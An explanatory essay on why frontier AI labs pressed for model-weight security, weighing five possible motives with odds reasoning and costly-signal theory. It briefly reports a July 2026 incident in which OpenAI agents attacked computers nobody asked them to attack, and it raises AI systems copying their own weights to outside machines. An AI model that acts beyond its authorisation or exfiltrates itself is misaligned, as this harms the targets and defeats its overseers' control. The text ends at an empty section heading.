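# Why frontier AI companies campaigned for stronger AI security: the competing explanations and the evidence

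## What the companies asked for and the five explanations

Since 2023, frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have pressed governments and one another to protect those models from theft. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) have all taken part. At various times they have asked for shared security standards, help from intelligence agencies, rules that would bind them, and restrictions on foreign competitors.

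Observers disagree about why AI companies asked for stronger security. A company would do so if it believed a stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, but also if it wanted to keep its product from competitors or win defence work. The requests differ a good deal in whom they burden and whom they benefit, so their details matter for judging the companies' motives.

### What a thief would take

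A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the weights as sequences of numbers stored in one or more files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model.

A stolen copy is as good as the original because nearly all the expense is in making the weights, and using them costs very little. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Engineers can memorise the architecture, and an attacker might infer it from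 the weights. The thief can then run the copy without the lab's restrictions or monitoring, and the lab can't recover it. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

A thief who steals only a model's weights gets a copy that will become outdated, without the lab's skill at building the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's memories. Some of them can leak in one short conversation.

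OpenAI pointed out that a lab can't protect model weights by keeping them offline, as people do with cryptocurrency in a "cold wallet". A model is useful mainly when customers and researchers can reach it, so the lab has to decrypt the weights and load them onto connected machines.

Others can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, gives the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which used distillation to transfer reasoning skills from its large R1 model to its own smaller models. It adds that some people accuse DeepSeek of training an earlier model on ChatGPT's outputs. Guarding the weight files doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller can use an ordinary customer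 account, so the lab has to monitor or limit what customers ask.

In a voluntary open release, the developer wants people to have the files. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells or gives access through its own service. RAND left openly released models out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file is pointless. A rule requiring secret weights for every capable model would forbid open release of those models, so weight security has commercial consequences that ordinary cybersecurity lacks.

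How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's scale has five security levels, each set by the strongest attacker a lab could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, including hobbyists and hackers who fire off untargeted attacks.
- SL2: most professional hackers, so long as they make only a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the lab's own disgruntled employees.
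- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of the sort the top countries can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), now in its first revision, attempts to specify what SL5 requires. A lab that really fears the best state hackers therefore has to ask the government for help. It is hard to infer a lab's motive from this, because a lab that only wants the government as a customer also has to approach it.

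RAND did not say which models need which level on its scale. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, so the scale is not entirely an outside view of the industry.

### The requests, 2023 to 2025

The labs were not pushing at a closed door. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, recall that the head of the National Security Agency and the US cyberspace ambassador had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models, and that the government had already briefed labs on the danger by July 2023. The main steps after that warning, and one just before it, were these:

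- June 2023: Google launched its Secure AI Framework, six general principles for building and running AI systems securely.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, as recorded in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 25 July 2023: Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed "two-party control", under which nobody can reach critical systems without a colleague's approval, and urged governments to treat AI labs much as they treat critical infrastructure.
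- May 2024: OpenAI proposed six measures for AI infrastructure, among them chips that keep weights encrypted until the moment of loading.
- 6 March 2025: Anthropic (2025), answering the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, asked for classified channels to the intelligence agencies, new security standards and tighter export controls.
- 13 March 2025: OpenAI (2025) asked the same officials for classified threat intelligence, a voluntary federal partnership and relief from state AI laws.
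- 13 March 2025: Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) sought "balanced" export controls, more sharing of threat information, and security protocols led by the market.

Some of the initiative came from the companies. The White House said that after a May 2023 meeting with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, it held another on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

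The July promises covered only unreleased weights and allowed their release "only when intended". This is presumably how Meta, which was then publishing some of its most advanced models, could sign alongside labs that published almost nothing. Although the document was about public safety, it used commercial language from the start. The detailed text had the companies treat those weights as "core intellectual property" and protect them like their most valuable trade secrets, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*.

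By 2025 the three labs wanted different things and had no single position on security. Anthropic called for export restrictions on "certain model weights". OpenAI wrote of controls on weights "if any", and wanted them balanced against the spread of American models abroad. It also asked Congress, in effect, to shield participating companies from state rules on frontier model security, and named California's SB 1047 bill as an example of such rules. Google complained that the Biden administration's last export rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, including Google itself.

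Anthropic was fairly pleased with the plan the administration published in July 2025. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission, but it still pressed for strict export controls and transparency standards.

### Four kinds of request

Most of what the labs asked for falls under voluntary standards, government help, binding rules on labs, or restrictions on others.

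Labs that adopt voluntary standards need more security staff and do research more slowly. Anthropic conceded that security can get in the way of productivity, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would do so. The standards can also mean work for suppliers. OpenAI wanted new features from chipmakers and audits of the cloud companies that host its models. The labs benefit by protecting their own property and gaining a reputation for security. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the company as a leader in defining AI security measures, and Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* calls Anthropic "a consistent advocate" for stronger controls. The public benefits when security prevents a theft that would have led to harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which commits the company to stricter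 security as its models become more capable, is also a voluntary standard, because Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it.

Taxpayers pay for the security help that government gives the labs. Intelligence officers collect and share warnings, vetting staff process security clearances, and the federal standards agency NIST writes technical standards, all at little or no charge to the labs. If theft of a model would hurt the country, that may be a good bargain for everyone. But the help also comes with business opportunities. OpenAI suggested rewarding companies that joined its proposed partnership with "glide paths" to government contracts, and asked for faster facility clearances so that labs could work on national security projects. Because a clearance lets a company both hear about Chinese hackers and bid for classified work, the request doesn't show which it wanted more.

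Anthropic went further than OpenAI or Google in supporting binding rules on labs. In 2023 it suggested starting with security requirements for companies that sell to the government, and thought mandates might eventually be appropriate. It expected procurement rules to work much like regulation of the whole market, because large cloud companies host many of the labs' models. In 2025 it said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed disclosure standards that would begin as "flexible, lightweight requirements".

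Such rules burden every lab, though not equally. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a federal transparency standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing". A rule like that would require little change from its proposer but more from a less prepared competitor. However, Anthropic maintained that even new labs without large resources could manage two-party control.

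A lab gives up the least when it requests restrictions on others, who bear most of the burden. Under export controls, chipmakers lose sales and Chinese labs lose computing power. Anthropic wanted the controls extended to the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and OpenAI wanted allied countries to ban Huawei's AI chips. Anthropic also gave a security reason for treating export controls and model theft together, arguing that a country denied the chips could get around the whole policy by stealing one model trained on them.

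This group also includes action against distillation and government testing of openly released models. Anthropic asked that the government be able to test any powerful model, "foreign or domestic", and cited its own finding that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the intent was plainly malicious. It also said that R1 was not yet dangerous in itself. A separate dispute arose in 2026 over how far such scrutiny should extend to open-weight models. Closed American labs stand to gain from nearly all of these measures, but whether the public gains depends on how dangerous the restricted chips and models are.

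### The five explanations

The argument about motive is usually wider than security. In September 2026 the Associated Press, in a story carried as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the labs had to gain from warning that their own systems were dangerous, and pointed to coming stock market listings, the midterm elections and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for years. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". For the security campaign in particular, there are five explanations to consider:

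- Fear of catastrophe. The people who run the labs believe that a stolen model could help someone cause mass deaths, or could slip out of human control in careless hands. They ask for security because a thief would run the model without the lab's safeguards.
- Protection of trade secrets. A competitor who copies a model can offer the same product without paying to develop it. The labs want standards, intelligence and law enforcement that keep their property theirs.
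- Pursuit of government contracts. Defence and intelligence agencies buy from suppliers they trust with secrets. Campaigning for security, and collecting clearances along the way, makes a lab look like one.
- Fit with hawkish politics on China. Washington has many China hawks, people who favour confronting China and restricting its access to technology, and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that Trump officials had made beating China a major priority. A lab that talks about Chinese spies gets a better hearing for its other wishes, from power lines to copyright law.
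- A wish to burden open-weight rivals. Companies that give their weights away undercut companies that charge for access, and they can't keep the weights secret without abandoning their way of doing business. Strict security rules would therefore hurt them most, a case of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve regulated firms rather than the public.

All five could be true of one company at once, in different proportions. They are also easy to confuse with neighbouring claims.

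One such claim, about effects, comes from Arnold, a political scientist who argues for military-grade rules for the riskiest models. He says federal partnerships would strengthen the leading labs financially, and he counts this as an advantage. A policy can therefore enrich Anthropic or OpenAI even when its advocate has other reasons for wanting it, so showing that a lab profits from a rule does not show that the lab asked for it in order to profit.

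A company's engineers, lobbyists and executives may support the same statement for different reasons. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, signed its 2025 submission, which reveals little about what worries its security team. In a clearer case described by the Associated Press, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause in development. By the agency's account, the labs treated the attention as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

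A company's argument for stronger security can be sound even if its motive is bad. Whether Chinese intelligence could steal a model's weights depends on its capabilities and the lab's defenses, and RAND and Arnold, who have no model to sell, argue that the danger is real. Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a lab's word for something, such as what its unreleased models can do. The requests themselves are weak evidence of motive, since a letter to the White House takes little effort to write. Burdensome actions that a company would be unlikely to take without the motive are better evidence.

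## How evidence can separate one motive from another

Suppose an AI executive tells a Senate committee that foreign spies may steal the company's model weights. An executive who feared a catastrophe would say this, but so would one who mainly wanted defence work, the goodwill of China hawks, help protecting trade secrets, or rules that open-weight developers couldn't meet. Because all five motives would lead to the same testimony, it is almost worthless as evidence of which one the executive has.

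Scholars of international relations call such statements cheap talk. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) describe cheap talk as statements that speakers lose nothing by making, and which therefore give little evidence of commitment. They think officials who stress the same goals for years may still shift a listener's beliefs a little. Most of what frontier labs have published about security since 2023 is cheap talk. A statement that hurts the speaker, such as a lab telling its customers that its defences are poor, is more informative.

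### Weighing evidence with odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the problem exact. In its odds form it compares two explanations, A and B:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Evidence is discriminating when this ratio is far from 1.

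Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be motivated by concern about catastrophe or by a wish to protect its trade secrets, so the odds are 1 to 1. The observer then learns that the lab has hired fifty security engineers. If a lab with either motive would do this with probability 0.9 (all the numbers here are invented), the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The observer has learned nothing about the lab's motive, however much it spent on the engineers.

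Suppose the lab then delays training its next model to improve security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in late 2026. Say a worried lab would delay with probability 0.4, and a lab that only wanted to keep its secrets would delay with probability 0.1, since the extra secrecy probably isn't worth the lost time. The ratio is now 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of concern rises from 50% to 80%.

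The delay is strong evidence of concern even though, on these numbers, a worried lab was more likely not to delay, because what matters is how much more likely a worried lab was to delay than an unworried one. Continuing to train is evidence against concern. The probability of no delay is 0.6 for a worried lab and 0.9 for an unworried one, so the odds of concern fall to 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%.

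Trusting and cynical observers will mostly disagree about the 0.1. A cynic might put it at 0.3, because a delay also placates regulators and can hide the late arrival of computer chips. The odds then reach only 4 to 3, or about 57%. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who accepted the same facts and the original likelihoods, including the 0.1, but began at 4 to 1 in favour of trade secrets would end at even odds after the delay.

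Repeated statements from one source can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.1, would together multiply the odds by about 2.6. But ten blog posts by one communications team aren't independent, so multiplying their ratios counts a single decision ten times.

The calculation also assumes that only one explanation can be true, but a lab can be both worried and greedy. It still works if the observer asks only whether the lab would have acted differently without the motive. "Concern" in the example then means enough concern to change what the lab does.

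### Costly signals

In its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. The report defined these signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. This definition is a little narrow, because some of the signals the report discusses burden the sender even when it keeps its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek gives a clearer account of the underlying logic, in which a signal works when a sincere sender will accept the losses it brings and an insincere one probably won't.

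Quek sorts the costs by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does next. This gives four kinds of cost, which CSET adopted. The security examples are illustrations.

- Tied hands: the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A lab promises in public not to train a more capable model until its security reaches a stated level.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays now and never gets the money back. A lab stops work for a month to rebuild its internal network.
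- Instalment costs: the sender pays later, whatever it does. A lab signs a ten-year contract for outside security inspections that it can't cancel.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays now but recovers some of the cost by following through. A lab builds a heavily isolated data centre years before any law requires one, and gets value from it only by moving its models there.

A promise ties a company's hands only as tightly as the penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a lab's customers may be just as forgiving about a security pledge. The lab may also be free to rewrite the pledge. Savine reports in the newsletter essay *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Anthropic dropped its core safety commitment three days before its refusal of Pentagon demands became public. An observer who had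 treated the old commitment as strong evidence would have had to discount it that week, though the refusal might then have counted in the company's favor. A company is legally liable for false statements in an S-1, the document it files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, so what it says there ties its hands more tightly than a blog post does.

With reducible costs, it helps to ask which future events would make the spending worthwhile. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters would reduce the harm it suffers in a war, so building them suggests that it is ready to fight. The isolated data centre is harder to interpret because it would be useful both to a lab that intends to lock up dangerous models and to one that goes on to win classified defence work.

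Quek tested how persuasive the four kinds of cost are in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that an imaginary Country X had threatened war over territory, and judged whether it would carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made the threat more credible only when they were high. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low, though in that version X recovered the full cost by carrying out the threat. The experiments measured what people find convincing, which isn't always good evidence.

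A large sacrifice can still fail to distinguish sincere actors from insincere ones. Patell and Guest imagine a country that is on course to gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to persuade its rivals not to strike first. An aggressive country would sacrifice even more than a peaceful one to reassure them, because it would gain the chance to attack later. Similarly, a lab that expected security rules to remove its main competitors might outspend a lab that was merely worried. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Even a very big security budget is small compared with that, so observers should measure a sacrifice against what the company stands to gain by looking sincere.

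Motives also change. In the standard models, a sender's intentions stay fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that real governments replace their staff and that individuals change their aims. This applies at least as much to companies that have grown as fast as the frontier labs. A sacrifice that Anthropic or OpenAI made in 2023 is fairly good evidence about the motives of the people who ran it then, but weaker evidence about the company's motives in 2026.

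CSET's own example of a costly signal from a company shows how much judgement it takes to infer a motive. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, CSET researchers interpret this as willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. That interpretation may well be right, but the lost revenue alone doesn't establish it. A lab with an unfinished chatbot, or too few computers to serve the public, would have waited too. The delay counts as a sacrifice only if Anthropic could have launched earlier and expected to gain by it.

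Some of the best evidence may come from sacrifices that a company didn't intend as signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments. Accidental signals are dangerous for a government trying to avoid a war, but they are often useful for studying motive, since a company can't have staged a sacrifice that it tried to keep quiet.

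### What each motive predicts

Before using the evidence, an observer has to say what each motive would lead a company to do. The entries below are inferences about how a lab would behave if it had only the motive in question, and a reader may reasonably dispute some of them.

| Conduct | Fear of catastrophe | Trade secrets | Government contracts | Fit with China hawks | Burden on open-weight rivals |
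|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the campaign | After models gain dangerous abilities | After theft or copying | Before and during bids | When hawks gain influence | After rivals release strong open-weight models |
| Binding rules | Supports them even if they slow the lab down | Wants laws against thieves, few rules for itself | Supports purchasing standards it already meets | Supports rules aimed at China | Supports rules that open-weight developers can't meet |
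| Spending beyond commercial need | Yes | No | Only what clearances and bids require | Little | Little |
| When a contract is at stake | Refuses terms it thinks dangerous | Accepts if its secrets stay safe | Gives way | Gives way, to avoid a quarrel with officials | No clear prediction |
| Open-weight models | Objects to dangerous ones from any country | Objects to those distilled from its own | Mostly indifferent | Objects to Chinese ones | Objects to any that take its customers |
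| Private statements | Deaths, misuse, loss of control | Copying and lost revenue | Clearances and budgets | What Washington wants to hear | Prices and market share |

Timing is rather weak evidence of motive, weaker than some of the other evidence in the table, because the possible triggers tend to occur together. In January 2025 the Trump administration took office and DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the timing of the labs' submissions to the White House that March fits nearly every motive in the table.

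If a company refuses a contract, that is strong evidence that it wasn't campaigning for stronger security to win contracts or to please China hawks. The refusal is much less useful for telling the other three motives apart.

A closed lab's treatment of open-weight models can help show whether it fears catastrophe or wants to burden competitors. The most useful evidence is how it treats models that are either dangerous or damaging to its sales, but not both. The most capable open models are usually both, so either motive predicts objections to them. A lab that fears catastrophe would probably object to a dangerous specialised biology model, even if ChatGPT's customers had no interest in it, and accept a cheap model that was popular with businesses but useless to a terrorist. A lab protecting its sales would probably do the reverse.

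Private statements have an advantage over public ones as evidence of motive, because the writer of an internal email usually isn't trying to persuade lawmakers. But executives know that emails leak and that courts can demand them, and employees may tell colleagues whatever the company's culture rewards.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In politics, the motives treated so far as competing explanations often combine. The economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that economists like him would get rid of those rules.

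*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because the laws removed their legal competition on Sundays. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. The story adds a role for moral argument to economists' theories of regulatory capture.

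Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that interested parties care about a rule's details, while moral campaigners may care mostly about its principle. This difference works as a test of motive. Bootleggers would never have backed a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they gained from closed bars only if people kept drinking. Yandle's signs of a bootlegger's influence include stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. In 1977 Congress required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, whether or not a plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors sold cleaner coal.

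The details of the rules a lab supports can help show its motive. One rule might forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model above a certain size, while another might forbid publishing a model that gives serious help to makers of biological weapons. Someone sincerely worried about the danger could support either. A lab whose rivals give away large, harmless models has a strong commercial reason to prefer the size limit, so its edits to a draft bill are better evidence of its motive than its support for AI security in general.

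Groups that want a policy for profit ("bootleggers") can adopt the moral arguments of those who want it on principle ("Baptists"). In 1998, American corn growers trying to save a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn, began citing its benefits for the climate. Which moral argument wins also depends on who is in power, according to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who served in several administrations. This matters for the China explanation because a lab that spoke of safety to one president and of beating China to the next may have had no principles, or it may have had the same worry throughout and framed it to suit each administration. A change in the policies a lab asks for is therefore better evidence of its motives than a change in how it argues for them.

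Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, who had moral and commercial motives respectively, were separate groups. In a frontier lab, people with each motive work for the same employer, and sometimes one person has both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that responsible practices have helped Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes win over customers, but also that the company has at many points given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. If the first claim is true, much of Anthropic's good conduct also helps its business, so that conduct can't show which motive is stronger. The second claim matters more here because it concerns occasions when the company had to choose between its mission and commercial gain.

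### Three errors

#### Inferring motive from benefit

Showing that a company stands to gain from a policy doesn't establish why it supported the policy, though much criticism of the labs does little more than that. Yandle's article gives a good example. In the early 1990s courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. Timber prices soared, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, up 81% on the year before. Even a forest owner that had never heard of the owl would have gained. Weyerhaeuser also employed biologists to look for owls on land it didn't own, which is better evidence of its motive.

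Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a similar warning by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching a group's preferences doesn't by itself prove that the group captured the regulator. They also tested a related suspicion, that companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. In 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. This contradicts a prediction of one plausible explanation based on self-interest, but it hardly clears the companies, which have many other ways to lobby.

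Before we consider other evidence, a company that would make a fortune from a rule deserves more suspicion than one that would lose by it. Karpf sensibly notes both that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and that Amodei's concern may be genuine. His main objection is to letting the industry police itself, and that objection holds whatever Amodei's motives are.

#### Treating a company as one mind

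*Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published while its co-author Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, which draws on reporting in *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confronted Toner about the paper and then tried to turn other directors against her. Altman reportedly admitted to being ham-fisted but denied being manipulative. The board fired him, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back four and a half days later. The board and the staff wanted different outcomes that week, so no single motive could be attributed to OpenAI.

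In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down. By October the press had a draft bill that the company's lobbyists had shared with congressional offices, and it left out the ideas in his call. Anthony Cimino, who leads the lobbying team, said some of them were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) granted that a company needn't ask for everything it wants in a bill it circulates, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a template. An outsider can't tell from the episode whether Amodei and the lobbyists disagreed or were working at different speeds.

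An action is better evidence of the motives of the people who control a company if they had to approve it. An expensive decision such as halting training needs the chief executive's approval. A communications team can publish a blog post more or less alone, so the post may reflect only what its writer believes.

#### Explaining everything

Some accounts of motive are so flexible that no conduct could count against them. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, for example, Trent (2026) describes a few days when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company reported on criminal misuse of Claude, and Amodei called for a slowdown, and concludes of all of it, "It is the product."

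Reactions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how hard it is to separate motives. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model but, because of its hacking abilities, gave access only to selected technology partners. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* presents this as a judgement that a broad release would not be responsible. After Anthropic added guardrails and put a Mythos model on sale, Marcus concluded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle".

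Marcus may be right about that. But suppose a critic thinks a lab interested only in publicity would withhold such a model with probability 0.9. The critic can then give an immediate release a probability of at most 0.1, so an immediate release should have counted heavily against the publicity theory. A critic who would have treated that release as more proof of greed is using probabilities that add up to more than 1.

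Anthropic's sympathisers can make the same mistake. Amodei argues that a company sets a better example when it leads the race, and they could use that argument to excuse every fast release as good for safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause for safety research, and then finish the race. Racing and pausing both fit that plan, so readers can check only the order in which they happen and how long each lasts.

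The essay *You can’t signal to rubes* objects that many people use "signalling" for any behaviour that tricks the gullible, without explaining why there are gullible people left to trick. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks the labs' stated fears are marketing should be able to name the audience, whether investors, officials or recruits, and explain why the competitors it harms haven't exposed the trick.

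A sceptic should also be able to name in advance some conduct that would be hard to explain as marketing, such as a lab giving up months of its lead to improve security and telling nobody. Someone who trusts the lab should likewise decide in advance which release or broken promise would end that trust.

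## Fear of catastrophe as the motive

The simplest explanation of the security campaign is that the people behind it believed what they said about the dangers of a stolen model.

Dario Amodei's worry about AI's risks predates his financial stake in Anthropic. He dates his work on them to 2016, years before he co-founded the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) quotes a March 2003 opinion piece in which Amodei warned scientists against becoming "amoral technicians". This history is decent evidence of Amodei's motives, but weaker evidence of the motives of Anthropic, which now has shareholders.

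### From theft to catastrophe

The argument for guarding model weights runs like this:

1. A frontier model can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or soon will.
2. The lab's safeguards keep most customers from getting that help.
3. A thief gets the model without the safeguards.
4. Nobody can recall the stolen copy or repair it.
5. The copy reaches a state or criminal group that wants to cause mass harm and has whatever else the attack requires.

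Safeguards fail once someone steals a model's weights. Some safeguards are separate programs on the lab's servers that screen requests and flag suspicious accounts, and a thief doesn't run those. The rest come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can remove those refusals with a little more training, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make.

Assessments of whether models are dangerous enough for stronger security to matter have changed since 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that within two or three years AI might fill in the missing steps for people attempting large biological attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" protections, a tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy that combines tighter security with filters against questions about weapons. The company hadn't established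 that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer rule that out. Its conduct was at least consistent with Amodei's forecast.

By 2026 the fear had widened to include swarms of AI agents acting on their own. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Weight security is relevant to this danger because it includes stopping an AI system from copying its own weights to an outside machine. A lab that cared only about human thieves and competitors would have little reason to think about self-copying.

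The last step of this argument is the weakest. The attackers best able to steal a frontier lab's model are state intelligence services, and a state that can do so can probably also hire biologists. Anthropic more or less conceded this in its policy. Its ASL-3 security standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, because Anthropic expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. Fear of bioterrorism therefore justifies defences against criminals and terrorists, somewhere around SL3 on RAND's scale. It doesn't obviously justify the far more expensive SL5, or a request for help against Chinese intelligence. To justify those, a lab would need to fear that a hostile state would use the model for cyberattacks, lose control of it through carelessness, or have it stolen in turn.

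Theft also adds to the danger only until other developers catch up. Amodei himself puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If many developers can build a comparable model within a year, theft brings the danger forward by a year at most. That year could still matter a lot, because defenders could use it to patch software or improve screening of DNA orders. But stolen weights would then be one of several routes to the catastrophe.

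RAND, which sells no models, gave similar advice in 2024. Its researchers catalogued 38 ways of attacking a lab to get its weights, and urged labs to keep fewer copies on fewer machines, give fewer people access, watch for insider threats and hire outsiders to attempt break-ins. This makes it hard to dismiss the case for security as something the labs invented for commercial reasons. RAND did have ties to the industry, though. Its researchers interviewed lab staff, and its president, Jason Matheny, was until December 2023 a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

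### The racing objection

Someone who fears a catastrophe might also have reason to be wary of strong weight security. If competitors can steal a model soon after a lab finishes it, labs gain less from being first and have less reason to spend billions trying. Secure weights preserve the advantage of being first, so they may encourage labs to race harder and take more risks.

The total danger is roughly:

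danger = (probability of theft × harm if stolen) + danger from racing

Better security reduces the danger from theft but may increase the danger from racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security cuts the probability of theft from 40% to 10%, and that a theft would do 10 units of harm. The danger from theft then falls from 4 units to 1. If the danger from racing rises from 5 units to 7, the total danger falls from 9 to 8, but if it rises to 9, the total increases to 10.

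In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by skimping on safety. In their model, teams skimp more when losing to a competitor is worse for them. Losing is less bad for a team that can steal the winner's model, so by that logic weak security would lead teams to skimp somewhat less on safety.

The best reply is that a lab can slow down only if its lead is safe. A company six months ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead, but not if a spy steals its new model the week it is finished. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), thinks something like this has happened. In his account, American labs made it harder for Chinese companies to distil their models, the Chinese companies began to fall behind, and the American labs came under less pressure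 to hurry.

Dearnaley also explains why a frightened lab might keep racing. Suppose, using roughly his figures, that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. Then Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends entirely on the gap between the two figures, and every lab's leaders are likely to believe there is such a gap in their own favour.

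Fear of catastrophe can lead a lab to demand stronger security, but only if the lab also holds some further belief about racing. How it uses a protected lead is evidence of that belief. A worried lab should use some of the lead to go slower, while a lab that wants to win should use none of it that way. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. A month after the filing, the company announced that it had slowed down.

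### The model Anthropic delayed

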